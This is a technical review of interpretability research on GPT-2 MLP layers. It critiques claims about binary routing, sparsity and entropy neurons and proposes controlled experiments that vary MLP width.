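*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* reports as its main result that 25 to 56% of GPT-2's tokens can go through the linear formula with less than a 1% increase in perplexity. On most layers, the gate doesn't have to choose tokens well to achieve this. If replacing an MLP on all tokens raises perplexity by 2%, replacing it on a random 40% should raise it by about 0.8%. The preprint does not report the perplexity for random routing, which would show how much the gate adds.

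At four of the 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium, the gated model outperformed the original by at most 0.10%. Balogh interprets this as a sign that the full MLP overfits. The improvement may be noise, because he measured it on 12,000 tokens and chose the best of four gate designs for each layer. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, its average over 12,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.09%.

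The two preprints also give different accounts of which tokens need the MLP. In GPT-2 Small, Balogh finds firing patterns up to 41 times more common on slightly nonlinear tokens than on linear ones. These patterns pick out function words such as "a" and "is", and he compares the MLP to a part-of-speech tagger. In GPT-2 Medium, 13 features of each token, including its part of speech and frequency, explained no more than 1.3% of the variation in δ. Tokens that seemed to need the MLP in some Wikipedia articles did not reliably need it in others (the correlation was 0.04).

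That near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Balogh listed a token as needing the MLP if its average δ exceeded 0.05 over ten or more occurrences. Since 5% of tokens in this layer have a δ of at least 0.45, the standard deviation must be at least about 0.1, which gives an average of ten values a standard error of at least 0.03. Chance must therefore have put many tokens on the list. The grammatical labels for neurons in GPT-2 Small still need testing on a second collection of text.

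### The claim that nonlinear MLPs are harmful

Balogh goes further and concludes that some of the middle MLPs in GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". He replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with fixed linear formulas, which raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09. After 2,000 steps of further training on WikiText-103, perplexity fell to 20.64, 10.2% below the original model's.

The original model had no such training, however, and training on Wikipedia articles should improve predictions on Wikipedia articles whether or not any MLP is linear. When Balogh fine-tuned the model with all its MLPs intact, perplexity fell by 14.8%. This control apparently had the longer training budget of a later experiment, so it is not a fair comparison for the 10.2% figure. It is closer to the linearized model after continued training, whose perplexity fell by 13.5%. The intact model still did slightly better,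 so the experiment provides no evidence that the four nonlinear MLPs did harm.

A third version achieved the largest improvement, 17.3%. It keeps the four nonlinear MLPs and blends each with its linear formula, using a trained gate that gives the MLP an average weight of 36%. The mixture may be useful, but Balogh reports no repeat runs, and a gap of 2.5 percentage points could partly reflect the two-stage training.

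The experiment is more informative about depth. After four MLPs were made linear, the other layers made up for almost everything the model had lost, given further training. How much a model needs one layer's nonlinearity therefore depends on what its other layers have learned to do. This makes it more plausible that depth alone could weaken a switching pattern.

### How many neurons stay silent

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that don't fire on a given token. If transformers behave like the toy models of superposition, sparsity should increase with MLP width.

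*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Zonglin Li and colleagues, 2022) as early evidence that ordinary training makes transformer MLPs sparse. Much of the early research used ReLU networks, but most recent models use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which outputs are small enough to ignore.

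Szatkowski and colleagues keep the outputs with the largest absolute values until these add up to a chosen fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. For outputs of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 with p = 0.8, they would keep the 5 and the 3, giving a sparsity of 60%. To find the highest sparsity the model tolerates, they lower p until its average accuracy on nine benchmarks falls to 99% of its original value.

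The table gives their results for ten models before instruction tuning. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the average number of neurons each MLP still uses per token.

| Model | Layers | Hidden width | Tolerated sparsity | Neurons still used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 26 | 6,912 | 50.2% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-4B | 34 | 10,240 | 58.6% | 4,200 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48 | 15,360 | 69.5% | 4,700 |
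| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 21,504 | 74.1% | 5,600 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 16 | 8,192 | 44.4% | 4,600 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 28 | 8,192 | 49.6% | 4,100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 11,008 | 71.2% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18,944 | 61.0% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 13,824 | 71.7% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 27,648 | 65.7% | 9,500 |

The Gemma models fit the prediction well. From the smallest model to the largest, the hidden width triples, while the number of neurons in use grows by only about 60%. But depth and model width also grow with each increase in size.

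The other two families suggest that hidden width is not the main cause. LLaMA3.2-1B and 3B have equally wide MLPs, yet the larger model tolerates more sparsity. Qwen2.5-7B has much wider MLPs than Qwen2.5-3B but fewer layers, and it tolerates less. The 14B and 32B Qwen models have the same model width, 5,120, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of hidden width. The 32B model has twice as many neurons per MLP and lower sparsity (65.7% versus 71.7%), but it also has 16 more layers. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the uneven growth of depth and width in the Qwen family.

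Training can change sparsity as much as size does. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, adds no neurons, yet it raises the tolerated sparsity of Gemma3-27B from 74.1% to 84.1% and lowers that of Qwen2.5-3B from 71.2% to 59.8%.

Tolerated sparsity also differs from firing as Balogh defines it. A neuron with an output of 0.3 counts as firing under his threshold of 0.1, but a model with many larger outputs may perform just as well without it. The increase in Gemma could mean that more neurons have outputs near zero, or that the larger models have more redundancy.

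### Sparse firing and coordinated switching

Sparsity is an average over neurons, whereas binary routing depends on which neurons fire together. Consider an MLP with 1,000 neurons, each of which fires on 10% of tokens. If they fire independently, about 100 neurons fire on each token, and the number almost always stays between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that all 1,000 fire on the same 10% of tokens. The average sparsity is 90% in both cases, but the MLP sorts tokens into two groups only in the second case.

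An increase in sparsity therefore doesn't show whether switching has become more or less coordinated. It also doesn't rule out consensus neurons, even though these fire on most tokens. Gemma3-27B still uses about 5,600 neurons per MLP at its tolerated limit, so a few could be nearly always on. In GPT-2 Small, the eight neurons in Balogh's pattern make up 0.3% of the MLP and would barely affect its average sparsity.

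One measurement by Szatkowski and colleagues does depend on how neurons vary together. They calculated the effective rank of the activations, which estimates how many independent directions they vary in. Relative to the number of neurons, effective rank falls as models get larger in both Gemma and LLaMA, so by this measure neurons in the larger models are less independent of one another. A few neurons with very large outputs could also lower the effective rank, so the measure is too coarse to detect an on/off pattern.

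A model can also have coordinated switching by design. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaces the MLPs in a transformer with large pools of linear neurons. For each token, a gating network scores the neurons in each pool and selects the top eight. Selecting one neuron means leaving out another, so the neurons can't switch independently.

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this design reached a perplexity of 18.19. Adding ReLU, GELU or Swish (another smooth activation function) to the neurons worsened the perplexity to between 20.6 and 21.1, so selection alone evidently provided enough nonlinearity. This somewhat supports the organizational account, since on/off selection was useful even with a very large number of neurons. But Schug built the selection into the model, so an ordinary MLP might not learn anything similar, and the selected neurons still have graded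 weights.

### Gated neurons

Most recent language models use gated activation functions, which change what it means for a neuron to be on. A GPT-2 neuron has one set of input weights, while a gated neuron has two. In SwiGLU, the version used in Llama and Qwen models, the neuron's output is

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x)

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve similar to GELU. Gemma uses GeGLU, which has GELU in place of Swish.

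When the gate input w_gate · x is 3, the output is 5.7 if the other input w_in · x is 2, and −5.7 if it is −2. When the gate input is −3, the output for either value is only about 0.28 in absolute value. The gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the other input determines the sign.

Balogh's definition of firing, an output above 0.1, doesn't work for gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both w_in and the output weights leaves a neuron's effect on the residual stream unchanged. But it also reverses the sign of the neuron's output, so the same model could have two different firing patterns depending on an arbitrary choice of sign. A search for binary routing in a gated model would have to define firing by the gate input or by the absolute value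 of the output.

The absolute value raises a problem that also arose in GPT-2 Small, where Balogh's results changed once he counted GELU's negative dip as firing. Swish dips lower, to about −0.28, and the neuron multiplies this gate value by its other input. If that input is 5, the output can reach −1.4. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which these weakly negative gate values clearly matter.

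Gating also means that a neuron can be on without being nearly linear. Doubling the input to a GELU neuron well inside its on range, from 3 to 6, roughly doubles its output, whereas doubling both inputs to a SwiGLU neuron that is on, from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4, roughly quadruples its output, from 5.7 to 23.9. A group of gated neurons that fire on most tokens would therefore not keep the MLP close to linear unless one of the two inputs to each neuron hardly varied. The consensus pattern in GPT-2 Small may have no direct equivalent in these models at any width.

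Bilinear MLPs, which multiply the two inputs without applying Swish or GELU, perform competitively. A product of two inputs is itself nonlinear, so their success only shows that models can do without a particular activation function. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* cites this finding to argue that we should not be surprised if a linear formula captures most of what an MLP does, but the result doesn't support that conclusion.

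### Single neurons as units in larger models

Studies of gated neurons suggest that many still have recognizable roles in wide MLPs. The capacity hypothesis would be somewhat more plausible if individual neurons lost those roles.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A neuron strengthens whatever it detects in the residual stream if the two point in similar directions, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. In all 12 models, the typical neuron tends to strengthen what it detects in the early layers and weaken it in the final ones. Many neurons also have gate and input weights that are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, so these neurons check for it in two ways. The analysis uses only the weights, so it can't show how often neurons fire or which ones fire together.

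In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of neurons directly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLPs, about 459,000 in total. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They estimated each neuron's influence on the choice from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the most influential neurons and set all the others to their average outputs. They then measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs.

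About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 preserved the preference almost completely. The method counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Such circuits were as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a model's activity into interpretable parts. In a second task, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that connect a city to its state, and changing these neurons' outputs changed the capital the model named.

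These neurons play different roles from those in Balogh's pattern. Arora and colleagues selected neurons for their effect on a specific answer, while Balogh selected his for how their firing relates to the nonlinear residual. A small circuit for verb agreement also doesn't imply that all tokens divide into two kinds. But the circuit does show that single neurons can be useful units in an MLP nearly five times as wide as GPT-2 Small's. So if a proper search found no binary routing there, we couldn't explain the result just by saying that individual neurons are meaningless in an MLP that wide.

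## Whether the pattern belongs to the last layer rather than to small models

GPT-2 Small has narrow MLPs, but its clearest switching pattern is also in the last of its 12 layers. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh argues that this position explains the pattern. The final MLP is the "last opportunity" to adjust a prediction, so he expects deeper GPT-2 models to have the same structure in their final MLPs, whatever their width.

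He reasons that MLPs at different depths do different jobs. A middle MLP works on an unfinished prediction, and later layers can build on or correct its output. The final MLP receives a nearly complete prediction, so the remaining decision is whether to correct it. That yes/no decision could plausibly lead to a binary firing pattern.

Balogh's measurements support the first part of this reasoning. He used the tuned lens, which trains a linear translation for each layer so that researchers can read a prediction from the unfinished residual stream. The top candidate is the correct next token 19.0% of the time after Layer 6, 34.9% after Layer 9, 37.3% after Layer 10 and 39.0% after Layer 11. The prediction is therefore almost complete before Layer 11, and already fairly complete before Layer 10, which adds only 2.4 percentage points. If a nearly complete prediction produces the pattern, Layer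 10 should show much of it too.

### The March survey

Balogh surveyed all 12 MLPs of GPT-2 Small twice and got conflicting results. The survey in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* used 500,000 tokens and searched each layer for neurons whose firing separates linear from highly nonlinear tokens.

The last column of the table gives the exclusivity we would expect if the exception neuron and a consensus neuron fired independently. This baseline is calculated from the exception neuron's firing rate. The consensus neurons' rates hardly affect it, as long as they fire on at least half of all tokens.

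| Layer | Average nonlinear residual | Exception neuron, firing rate | Consensus neurons | Exclusivity | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | N2053, 9% | 1 | 94% | 91–92% |
| 1–3 | 8.2–11.7 | none | none | – | – |
| 4–6 | 11.9–16.0 | none | none | – | – |
| 7 | 19.2 | N1990, 8% | 1 | 99% | 92–93% |
| 8 | 22.8 | N589, 27% | 3 | about 85% | 73–79% |
| 9 | 28.1 | N1999, 15% | none | – | – |
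| 10 | 35.9 | N1858, 20% | 3 | about 85% | 80–83% |
| 11 | 44.1 | N2123, 10% | 7 | 93–98% | 90–91% |

Layers 1 to 3 instead have what Balogh calls a gateway neuron, which fires mainly on slightly nonlinear tokens, and no consensus group. Layers 4 to 6 have neither. He concludes that the full architecture develops with depth and that Layer 11 is its clearest case, "not an isolated anomaly".

The growth is uneven, and Balogh describes it inconsistently. His table lists three consensus neurons and no gateway neuron in layer 10, but he writes that layers 9 and 10 have exception and gateway neurons without a clear consensus group. He also counts six layers with consensus structure (0 and 7 to 11), but the table has only five, because layer 9 has no consensus neurons.

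Balogh adds that the consensus gradient is perfectly steady in all five layers from 7 to 11. This is a much weaker test in some layers than in others. Seven consensus neurons give eight levels, and eight unrelated firing rates would be in falling order only once in 40,320 cases. Layer 7 has one consensus neuron and so only two levels, which would be in falling order half the time by chance. Layer 9 has no consensus neurons, so it has no gradient to test.

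Exclusivity doesn't distinguish Layer 11 either. The pairs in layers 7 and 8 exceed the baseline by at least six percentage points, about as much as those in Layer 11. Layer 11 differs in its number of consensus neurons, but that number depends on the cutoff Balogh chose, which the preprint doesn't give for the survey. In Layer 11, the seven consensus neurons come from a list of the eight neurons with the largest differences in firing rate, so a longer list might have produced a larger group.

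### The April survey

A month later, Balogh reported that no earlier layer has a comparable structure. This survey used 102,400 tokens and looked instead for exception neurons that fire together. The table gives the highest overlap between two of the selected neurons, as well as their enrichment, which is a neuron's firing rate on exception tokens divided by its rate on all tokens.

| Layer | Exception firing rate | Highest overlap | Enrichment |
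|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6–15% | 0.06–0.16 | 1.06–1.17 |
| 4–6 | 12–15% | 0.13–0.18 | 1.11–1.21 |
| 7–9 | 25–36% | 0.26–0.36 | 1.06–1.09 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.384 | 1.05 |
| 11, automatic search | 10.9% | 0.123 | 1.15 |
| 11, neurons already known | 11.3% | 0.998 | 2.0 |

Balogh calls the difference between the 0.384 in Layer 10 and the 0.998 in Layer 11 a qualitative gap. But the 0.384 comes from the automatic search, which missed the known group in Layer 11. By that search, the overlap in Layer 11 is lower than in any layer from 4 to 10, so the final MLP doesn't stand out.

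The overlaps may also be weak evidence of coordination. In each row from the automatic search, the highest overlap is close to the exception firing rate. In Layer 10, for example, the overlap is 0.384 and the firing rate is 38.5%. Two unrelated neurons can produce this match. If one fires on every token and the other on 38.5% of them, they fire together on 38.5% of the tokens where at least one fires, so their overlap is 0.385.

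Firing rates could also explain the overlap of 0.998, which comes from the "Core" neurons, which fire on 90 to 100% of exception tokens. Two independent neurons that each fire on 99.9% of those tokens would overlap by 0.998. Balogh points out that the highest overlap in an untrained model is only 0.53. But that model's exception neuron fires on about 64% of tokens, and two independent neurons with that rate would overlap by 0.47. A fair comparison between layers would subtract the overlap expected from each pair's firing rates.

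The enrichment of 2.0 is hard to reproduce from the preprint's detailed figures. The highest value among them for Layer 11 is 1.41, for N2123, which scores high automatically because its own firing defines the exception tokens. The next highest, 1.33 for N584, is only slightly above the 1.21 found elsewhere.

### Whether both surveys can be right

The two surveys' results may be compatible, because they cover different relationships. The March survey tested for an exception neuron that is silent when the consensus neurons fire, and the April survey tested for several exception neurons that fire at the same time. A layer could have the first arrangement without the second. This may be true of layer 10, where the March survey found three consensus neurons and the April survey found no tightly linked group.

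The definitions of firing also differ, since only the April survey counts negative outputs below −0.1. This may be why the exception neurons in layers 7 to 10 fire on 25 to 38.5% of tokens in the April results but on 8 to 27% in the March results. The searches may also have picked different neurons. Balogh writes that he repeated the full characterization at all 12 layers, but his list of limitations describes layers 7 and 10 as "only sketched".

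If the March survey is right, the structure builds up over roughly the last 40% of the layers, and a search of a deeper model such as GPT-2 Medium should find parts of it from about Layer 14 on. If the April survey is right, only Layer 23, the last layer, should have it.

### Heavier demands on the same width

All 12 MLPs have the same width, so the capacity hypothesis can explain the differences between them only if late MLPs must do more computation. The average nonlinear residual rises with every layer, from 8.2 in Layer 1 to 44.1 in Layer 11, so under this hypothesis the final MLP would be the first to run out of capacity.

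This explanation fits the broad trend but not the details. If a shortage of neurons caused the pattern, we would expect the layers with the largest residuals to have the most consensus neurons. But Layer 8 has three, while Layer 9 has none despite its larger residual. Layer 0 has one, although its residual is smaller than those of Layers 2 to 6, which have none.

The length of the nonlinear residual is also a poor measure of how complicated an MLP's computation is. A later MLP that adds longer vectors to the residual stream will have a longer nonlinear residual even if its computation is no more complicated. Dividing by the length of the MLP's whole output would correct for this. In Layer 11, the average output length is about 86, so the nonlinear residual is about half as long as the output. Balogh doesn't report output lengths for the other layers, so we can't tell whether this ratio rises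 with depth.

### The prediction for Medium and Large

If the pattern belongs to the last layer, it should appear in Layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium and Layer 35 of GPT-2 Large. Balogh calls this prediction untested. His measurements in Layer 35 don't test it, because he used neuron numbers taken from GPT-2 Small.

His experiments with linear replacements give only weak evidence for this account. In Medium, replacing the final MLP with a linear formula hurt performance the most, as the account would suggest, but in Large the most harmful replacement was at Layer 31, four layers before the end.

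Finding the pattern in both final MLPs would count against the capacity hypothesis. It would fit the organizational account, with the addition that the pattern is useful mainly at the end of a model. Finding the pattern in neither final MLP would count against the last-layer account, but it would not show that width is the reason.

In GPT-2 Small, Layer 11 is both the last layer and the twelfth. A further test could separate the two by training models with the same width but 10, 12 and 14 layers. If the pattern belongs to the last layer, it should appear in Layer 9 of the 10-layer model and Layer 13 of the 14-layer model. The capacity hypothesis gives no reason to expect the pattern to follow the last layer so exactly, although a shallower model might also give each MLP more work to do.

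### How entropy neurons use the final normalization

Entropy neurons are better evidence that final MLPs have something in common across model sizes. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons, including N2123, adjust the model's confidence through the final normalization.

A small example shows how this works. The final normalization subtracts the average of the residual stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation.

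Suppose a residual stream has four numbers, (1, −1, 1, −1). The first is the score for "Monday", the second is the score for "Tuesday", and the unembedding ignores the other two. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalization changes nothing. With scores of 1 and −1, "Monday" gets a probability of 88%.

Now an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 6, −6), which gives (1, −1, 7, −7). The neuron hasn't changed either score, but the standard deviation is now 5. After normalization the scores are 0.2 and −0.2, and the probability of "Monday" falls to 60%. "Monday" still ranks first, but the model is much less confident.

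This hedge raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.51 if "Monday" is correct and lowers it from 2.13 to 0.91 if "Tuesday" is correct. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if "Monday" is wrong in more than about 24% of such cases.

In the example, the neuron's whole effect passes through normalization, compared with about 80% for the real entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small.

The mechanism makes the last-layer account more specific about why the final MLP would be different. A long vector from an earlier MLP would also change the normalization in every later layer and so disturb the computations there, but no layers follow the final MLP.

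Neurons before the final MLP can also control confidence. In Layer 22 of their GPT-2 Medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron whose output direction is nearly opposite to that of the entropy neuron in the final layer. When they raised its output, the model became more confident. Stolfo and colleagues examined only final layers, so their results can't show how rare such neurons are in earlier layers.

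### Entropy neurons among Balogh's neurons

Stolfo and colleagues selected six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. At least four of them, including N2123, are among the 20 neurons in Balogh's exception handler. A fifth, N2870, is not. The text of their paper doesn't give the sixth neuron's number. It could be N1611, another Core neuron, but the text doesn't confirm this.

A random draw of 20 neurons from the MLP's 3,072 would include an average of 0.04 of the six, so the overlap with Balogh's 20 is clearly not chance. It doesn't have to mean that both studies found the same mechanism, though, since Balogh's neurons supply most of the output length on exception tokens and entropy neurons have unusually large output weights.

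The largest model in which Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons, LLaMA2 7B, has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. Its strongest entropy neuron, neuron 3228 in the final layer, lowers the model's confidence in the same way as N2378. When they capped the neuron's output at its average, the model became more confident, and its loss fell on correct predictions and rose on wrong ones.

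N2123 therefore belongs to a type of neuron that much larger models also have, so its large output weights and small effect on the prediction are unlikely to be by-products of a narrow MLP.

Finding entropy neurons in other models doesn't show that those models use binary routing, because an entropy neuron could just as well vary its output gradually with the model's confidence. It also doesn't show that they have consensus neurons, because the consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small are not among the neurons identified there as entropy neurons.

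Entropy neurons also weaken the argument that late MLPs have more to compute. The output of a neuron like N2123 can increase the norm of the nonlinear residual, so some of the large residual in Layer 11 may come from confidence control rather than a shortage of neurons.

Training settings may also have an influence. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero. With dropout, the unembedding had more input directions that barely affect its output, and they suspect that this encourages entropy neurons to form. If so, two models of the same width and depth could have different numbers of entropy neurons, so a comparison of final MLPs should keep dropout the same.

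### Late layers in other training runs

Gurnee and colleagues found another difference between late layers and the rest in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. They examined how each neuron's output weights affect the scores of all tokens. A "prediction neuron" raises the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while a "suppression neuron" lowers the scores of such a set. Prediction neurons become more common after the midpoint of the network, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end.

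The same shift occurs in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Suppression neurons fire more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so they seem to reduce the model's confidence in a plausible guess. This fits Balogh's idea that the end of the model corrects a nearly complete prediction. The shift persists as models get larger, which supports the view that it depends on a layer's position. But Gurnee and colleagues measured it from output weights, which don't show whether neurons switch on and off together.

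Individual neurons recur across seeds more often in GPT-2 Small (4.16%) than in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%). Something other than width or depth must explain the difference, because Pythia-160M also has 12 layers and 3,072 neurons per MLP, but only 1.26% of its neurons recur. Results from GPT-2 Small may therefore not hold even for other models of its size.

The recurring neurons tend to have large weights and to fire rarely but strongly. N2123 fits this description better than the consensus neurons do. Neurons active on nearly all tokens are mostly in the first quarter of the network and seldom recur. A search in another training run may therefore find a close match for the exception neuron more easily than for any particular consensus neuron, even if both models have some group of neurons that plays the consensus role.

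The later paper *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that the share of recurring neurons in five GPT-2 Small models grew from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. In layers 10 and 11, more than 90% of the neurons that recurred at one checkpoint still did at the next, while the middle layers were less stable. Late layers therefore settle into roles that different training runs share, which makes them a promising place to look for a recurring pattern.

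However, stable neurons are not necessarily important. Setting the recurring neurons to zero changed the predictions most in the first layer, not the last. The paper reports that removing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, had minimal effect. Taken literally, this is implausible, because removing the last MLP alone raises GPT-2 Small's perplexity by 17%. The comparison may have used a smaller sample.

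Running Balogh's search on the saved checkpoints of these models would show whether the consensus neurons appear before the exception neuron or at the same time.

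## Training narrower and wider models as a test

Comparing existing GPT-2 models can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. New models that differ only in width would avoid this problem. Balogh suggests "width-reduced GPT-2 variants" as a test of the capacity hypothesis but doesn't describe how to build or compare them.

### Two sets of models

The first set of models would keep GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and model width of 768 and vary only the MLP hidden width. Every model would train on the same text, with several random seeds at each width.

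| Hidden width | Neurons per dimension of the residual stream | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 82 million |
| 1,536 | 2 | 96 million |
| 3,072 | 4 | 124 million |
| 6,144 | 8 | 181 million |
| 12,288 | 16 | 294 million |

This set of models tests the capacity hypothesis most directly. The hypothesis predicts a sharper division between tokens in the narrow models, while the organizational account predicts the same sharpness at every width. Width could also affect where the pattern appears. Balogh found no consensus neurons in Layers 1 to 6 of GPT-2 Small. If a shortage of neurons causes the pattern, cutting every MLP to 768 neurons should make it appear in some of those layers too, whereas the last-layer account predicts that it will stay in Layer 11.

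The second set would keep 12 layers and 3,072 neurons per MLP and vary the model width, for example 384, 768 and 1,536. If capacity means the absolute number of neurons, the division should stay the same. If it means neurons per dimension, the division should be sharpest at 1,536, where each dimension has only two neurons. Under the argument from noise, the switching should instead be sharpest at 384, provided that the smaller residual stream carries about as many features at once as the larger ones.

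Model width may also change how often neurons fire. *Sparsing Law* (2024) compared ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters at nine ratios of model width to number of layers. The share of neurons that fire rose steadily up to a ratio of about 114, then stayed near 8%. The ratios in the second set would be 32, 64 and 128. But the paper's models were all the same size, so the wider ones had fewer layers, and the result may not carry over to models with 12 layers each.

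A useful variation would change the width of only the last MLP and leave the other eleven at 3,072 neurons. Narrowing every MLP might leave more work for the last one, making it hard to separate the effect of its width from the effect of the extra work. Changing one MLP should also affect the loss much less than changing all twelve.

### Unequal loss, learning rates and seeds

Narrower models usually end training with a higher loss. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories and fitted the final loss with

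loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Here M is the hidden width divided by the model width, and K is the number of neurons that may fire on each token. At a fixed K, doubling M lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and a 16-fold increase lowers it by 10%. It is only a guess that GPT-2 follows the same rule, but if it does and the widest model reaches a loss of 3.5 (a perplexity of 33), the narrowest would reach 3.9 (a perplexity of 49).

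If binary routing develops as a model improves, it would look weaker in the narrow models just because they predict less well. We should therefore compare the models twice, once after equal numbers of training tokens and once at equal loss. For the equal-loss comparison, we would take each wider model from the point in training where it reached the narrowest model's final loss. The learning rate is still high at that point, which makes the weights noisier, so we would train each of these models a little longer with a falling learning rate before matching the losses. If the trend with width is the same in both comparisons, neither loss nor training time is a likely explanation.

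The learning rate can change how a model uses its neurons. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained six-layer models with 32,768 neurons per MLP at four peak learning rates. The table shows the share of neurons that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

| Peak learning rate | First MLP | Last MLP | All MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
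| 0.001 | 37.4% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.002 | 24.8% | 98.0% | 72.2% |
| 0.003 | 13.3% | 95.6% | 69.7% |
| 0.005 | 19.9% | 88.1% | 69.9% |

The model with a learning rate of 0.003 performed best. A rate that suits 3,072 neurons may not suit 12,288, so each width needs its own search. Measuring the pattern at the second-best rate as well would show how much the pattern depends on the learning rate.

Results may also vary between runs with the same settings. In the table, the first MLP used 13.3% of its neurons in the standard setting, but Wild and Anderson report 22.7% for that setting in another experiment and don't explain the difference.

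Suppose the consensus gradient varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With five seeds per width, the difference between two widths would have a standard error of 9.5 points, so only differences of about 19 points or more would stand out. The slope of a line fitted to all 25 models across the five widths would have a standard error of about 2 points per doubling of width, which is small enough to detect a fairly modest trend.

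### More neurons mean more candidates

A layer with 12,288 neurons has 16 times as many to choose from as one with 768, so its best-looking neurons will usually look better even if width has no effect. Suppose the difference in firing rate between highly nonlinear and linear tokens is normally distributed across neurons, with a standard deviation of 15 points at every width. The largest difference would average about 47 points among 768 neurons, 53 among 3,072 and 58 among 12,288.

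Measuring the chosen neurons on new tokens removes the effect of chance in the sample of tokens, but it doesn't solve this problem, because these differences between neurons are real and a wide layer has more neurons to choose from.

One remedy is to draw many random subsets of 768 neurons from each wider layer, search each subset separately and average the results. This is fair if the number of exception neurons grows in proportion to width. If each layer has only one, it introduces the opposite bias and puts wide layers at a disadvantage, because a random subset of 768 neurons from a layer of 12,288 will include the exception neuron only one time in 16.

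Running both searches therefore makes sense. If the pattern weakens with width even in the full search, which favors wide layers, that would be strong evidence for the capacity hypothesis. If it weakens only in the subset search, the reason could be that the subsets often miss the important neurons.

Both searches also need a null test with the same number of candidates. A good null would rank the tokens by an arbitrary property that they really have, such as their position along a random direction in the MLP's input, and repeat the whole search. Doing this for a few hundred random directions would show how well the best neurons at each width track an arbitrary property. We could then compare across widths how far the real pattern exceeds this baseline. Shuffling the residual lengths among 500,000 tokens would be a weaker test, because the largest difference in firing rate would be only one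 or two points at any width.

### What to measure

The experimenter must first choose a definition of firing that works at every width. If neurons in wider MLPs have smaller outputs, fewer of them will pass a fixed firing threshold of 0.1. The consensus gradient in GPT-2 Small depends heavily on the threshold, so a change in output scale alone could look like an effect of width. Counting a GELU neuron as firing whenever its input is positive avoids this problem.

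The main measure should be how well the on/off states of a small group of neurons identify the 5% of tokens with the longest nonlinear residuals, scored by AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). For N2123 alone, Balogh's figures imply an AUC of about 0.87, because the neuron fires on 80.7% of those tokens and 7.6% of the rest. This is probably somewhat too high, because he selected the neuron using the same tokens.

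A high AUC doesn't show whether the division is abrupt or gradual. To measure this, we can average the residual length at each consensus level and divide the largest step between neighboring levels by the total range. With seven consensus neurons, equal steps would give 14% and a single jump 100%. Balogh reports only output lengths by level, which give (194.1 − 155.5) / (194.1 − 70.0), or 31%. By this measure, the division in GPT-2 Small is closer to gradual than abrupt.

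Two more measures apply to single neurons. The share of a neuron's inputs between −2 and 2, where GELU bends, shows how sharply the neuron switches. The AUC of the best single neuron shows whether any one neuron has a clear role. Superposition theory predicts that such neurons will be less common in narrow MLPs.

### Hypothetical results

All the numbers in this table are invented. The table gives "largest step" and "group AUC", both defined above, for the last MLP of the narrowest and widest models in the first set.

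| Largest step, 768 → 12,288 neurons | Group AUC, 768 → 12,288 neurons | Further finding | Would favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 16% | 0.90 → 0.90 | Same trend at equal loss | Capacity hypothesis |
| 31% → 30% | 0.90 → 0.89 | Similar pattern in several late layers | Organizational account |
| 31% → 30% | 0.90 → 0.89 | No pattern before the last layer | Last-layer account |
| 16% → 45% | 0.75 → 0.92 | Best single neuron also improves | Neither main explanation |
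| 60% → 16% | 0.90 → 0.90 | No trend at equal loss | Neither main explanation |
| 15% to 60% between seeds at 3,072 | 0.65 to 0.90 between seeds at 3,072 | No trend with width | Neither main explanation |

The first result would not show how to measure capacity, but the second set of models could. If the largest step stayed the same as model width changed, the absolute number of neurons would matter. If that step was largest at a model width of 1,536, the number of neurons per dimension would be the better measure.

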